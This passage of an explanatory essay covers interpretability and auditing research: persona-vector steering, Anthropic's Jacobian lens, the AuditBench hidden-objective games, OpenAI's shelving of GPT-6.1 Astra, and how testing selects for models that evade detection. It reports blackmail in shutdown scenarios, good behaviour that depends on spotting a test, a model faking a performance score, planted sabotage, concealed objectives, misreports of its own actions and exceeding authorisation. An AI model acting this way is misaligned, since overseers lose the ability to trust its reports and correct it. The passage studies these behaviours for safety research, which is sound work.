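Both methods can mislead. A direction captures everything that differs between the two sets of sentences, including differences that nobody intended. *VSPO* (2026) notes that steering can depend heavily on the layer and strength that researchers choose, and may affect several traits at once. Findings about one model also may not apply to another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that behaviours that appear as ordinary persona directions in one model act as safety-sensitive policies in another, where the standard procedure doesn't recover them.

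Developers can use a direction to audit a finished model or to screen its training data. To screen data, they could measure every example answer along the direction for flattery and review the ones that score unusually high. A high score wouldn't prove that an example does harm. In the experiments on persona features, web documents that strongly activated harmful features did not reliably make a model misaligned.

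### Persona vectors and steering during training

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree) and hallucination (the tendency to make things up). Developers can subtract a vector while a finished model writes. They can also use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

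The reason for adding the unwanted trait is the same as for inoculation prompting. If the added vector already makes the network flatter users, gradient descent should build less flattery into the parameters, and most of the flattery should disappear when the vector is removed.

Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on a test of general knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also changed how models respond to harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that showed one of the two traits. Without steering, the models expressed the trait in their training data at rates of 89 to 100 percent. The table shows the results with the strongest steering tried. Its last column gives the share of harmful requests in one benchmark that succeeded after training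 on the hallucination data.

| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on harmful requests than on hallucination. To explain this welcome side effect, Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weakened the models' refusals and that steering may have counteracted the damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's rate on the same benchmark rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while its rate of complying with unsafe prompts on another fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent.

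Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain the small changes. The large changes show that a direction called "hallucination" can affect much more than hallucination. General knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the researchers varied the steering strength, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the effect on refusals.

### Words that a model doesn't write

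Paired sentences can reveal only traits that somebody thought to look for. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that doesn't require a guess in advance, the Jacobian lens. They describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate

*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

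over many token positions in 1,000 prompts. This measures how a small change at the layer tends to affect the network's last layer, at the same token or later ones. The network already has a fixed way to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. Combining the two gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary, namely the pattern that tends to make the model write that token now or later. Averaging over many prompts matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

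The lens turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words, many of which the model never writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the list partway through the network, and the model answers "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6", which showed that the lens had found a step the model was using.

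The researchers also applied the lens to one of the shutdown scenarios in which earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns related to being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, so its perfect record overstated how much it had improved. But removing the patterns also put the network in a state that training never produced, which may explain some of the blackmail.

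In a second case, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Auditors could see the edit without the lens, but the lens added evidence that it was not an innocent mistake. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the false data look plausible, but a single word could be interpreted in other ways.

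The lens revealed more in a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. It showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests, even where the code looked unremarkable. It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. These words were much easier to interpret because the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model.

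Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, and the patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of a network's activity. Much of the rest seems to handle well-practised skills. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in a model reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A well-practised habit of satisfying graders might likewise operate without the lens showing any word that reveals it.

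### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors of a new model don't know what they are looking for, or whether there is anything to find. Researchers imitate this situation with auditing games. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then searched for it, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and people can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

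*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that the search could be repeated. The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Each version learned its behaviour from either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then trained it not to confess, using either a milder method or one that also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours and methods gave 56 models.

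The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that has the target continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that has the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
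| Chat, and a helper model that supplies the openings of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Having the model write users' messages worked especially well for the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how it treated people from different companies. None of the tools that used activations helped find this behaviour.

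Tools that used activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training. The same tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 points on models whose training had penalised confessions. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on tests of its code, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

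These results show that an investigator can have an informative signal and still be far from the right conclusion. The tools did help in some cases, though, and a more capable investigator might use internal evidence better. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out.

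### Why some checks should stay out of training

Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector as evidence, because the model may stop triggering it without giving up the behaviour.

Suppose a check flags 80 percent of deceptive models and 5 percent of honest ones. An honest model is then 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely to pass as a deceptive one. If developers train against the check until it flags only 10 percent of deceptive models, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and passing is almost no evidence of honesty. A check that had no role in training remains more informative because gradient descent has not optimized the model to pass it.

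The results in *AuditBench* partly support this. The models were trained not to confess in conversations, so the training didn't directly cover how they continue raw text. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the raw-text tool succeeded 86.6 percent of the time after the milder form of this training and 82.6 percent after the harsher form. But a separate check can also fail, since no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points among models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the harsher training.

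The choice is harder when an internal finding could improve training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity". Removing the activation patterns for those words largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that they affected behaviour. But an auditor who later found "honest" in this model's activations should give it less weight than before the training, because the training had put it there.

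### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

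GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI therefore has to train models that persist through obstacles but still stop when they reach a limit. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. The agent that got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September was a different model.

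OpenAI can hold back a model while it looks for the cause of a fault, which natural selection can't do with a generation of organisms. It plans to investigate the cause of the regression while it continues to refine the underlying model. This is an advantage, but the reported faults showed up in the model's behaviour, and the same checks might have passed a model that stayed within its limits whenever it detected signs of a test.

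### What repeated testing selects for

Suppose a developer's methods would produce 700 sound models out of every 1,000, along with 200 that misbehave openly and 100 that misbehave only when detection seems unlikely. If tests catch 95 percent of the first kind of misbehaving model and 5 percent of the second, then 10 of the first and 95 of the second pass, along with all 700 sound models.

Testing has helped a lot, cutting the share of bad models from 30 percent to 13 percent. But hidden offenders have gone from a third of the bad models to 90 percent of them. Discarding models that fail tests selects for good conduct in tests, which both sound models and hidden offenders show.

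A developer should also trust a passing version less if many earlier versions failed, unless something in the training has changed. If the methods produced only 10 sound models out of 1,000, with 890 open offenders and 100 hidden ones, about 150 would pass and only 7 percent of those would be sound.

Discarding finished models that fail a test selects for passing it much more weakly than gradient descent against the test does. Choosing one model out of 100 provides at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection, whereas training can adjust every parameter to satisfy the test. But after a failure, developers usually change the data or rewards rather than retrain with the same methods. These changes gradually pass information about the tests into training, even if no test is ever used as a reward.

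The value of inspecting a network before release depends on what its developers change in response. If OpenAI found that rewarding persistence had trained GPT-6.1 Astra to ignore limits, it could correct those rewards and then check the next version with tests it had not used to make the correction. If it instead adjusted the training until the model passed the original tests, it would be selecting for whatever passes those tests.
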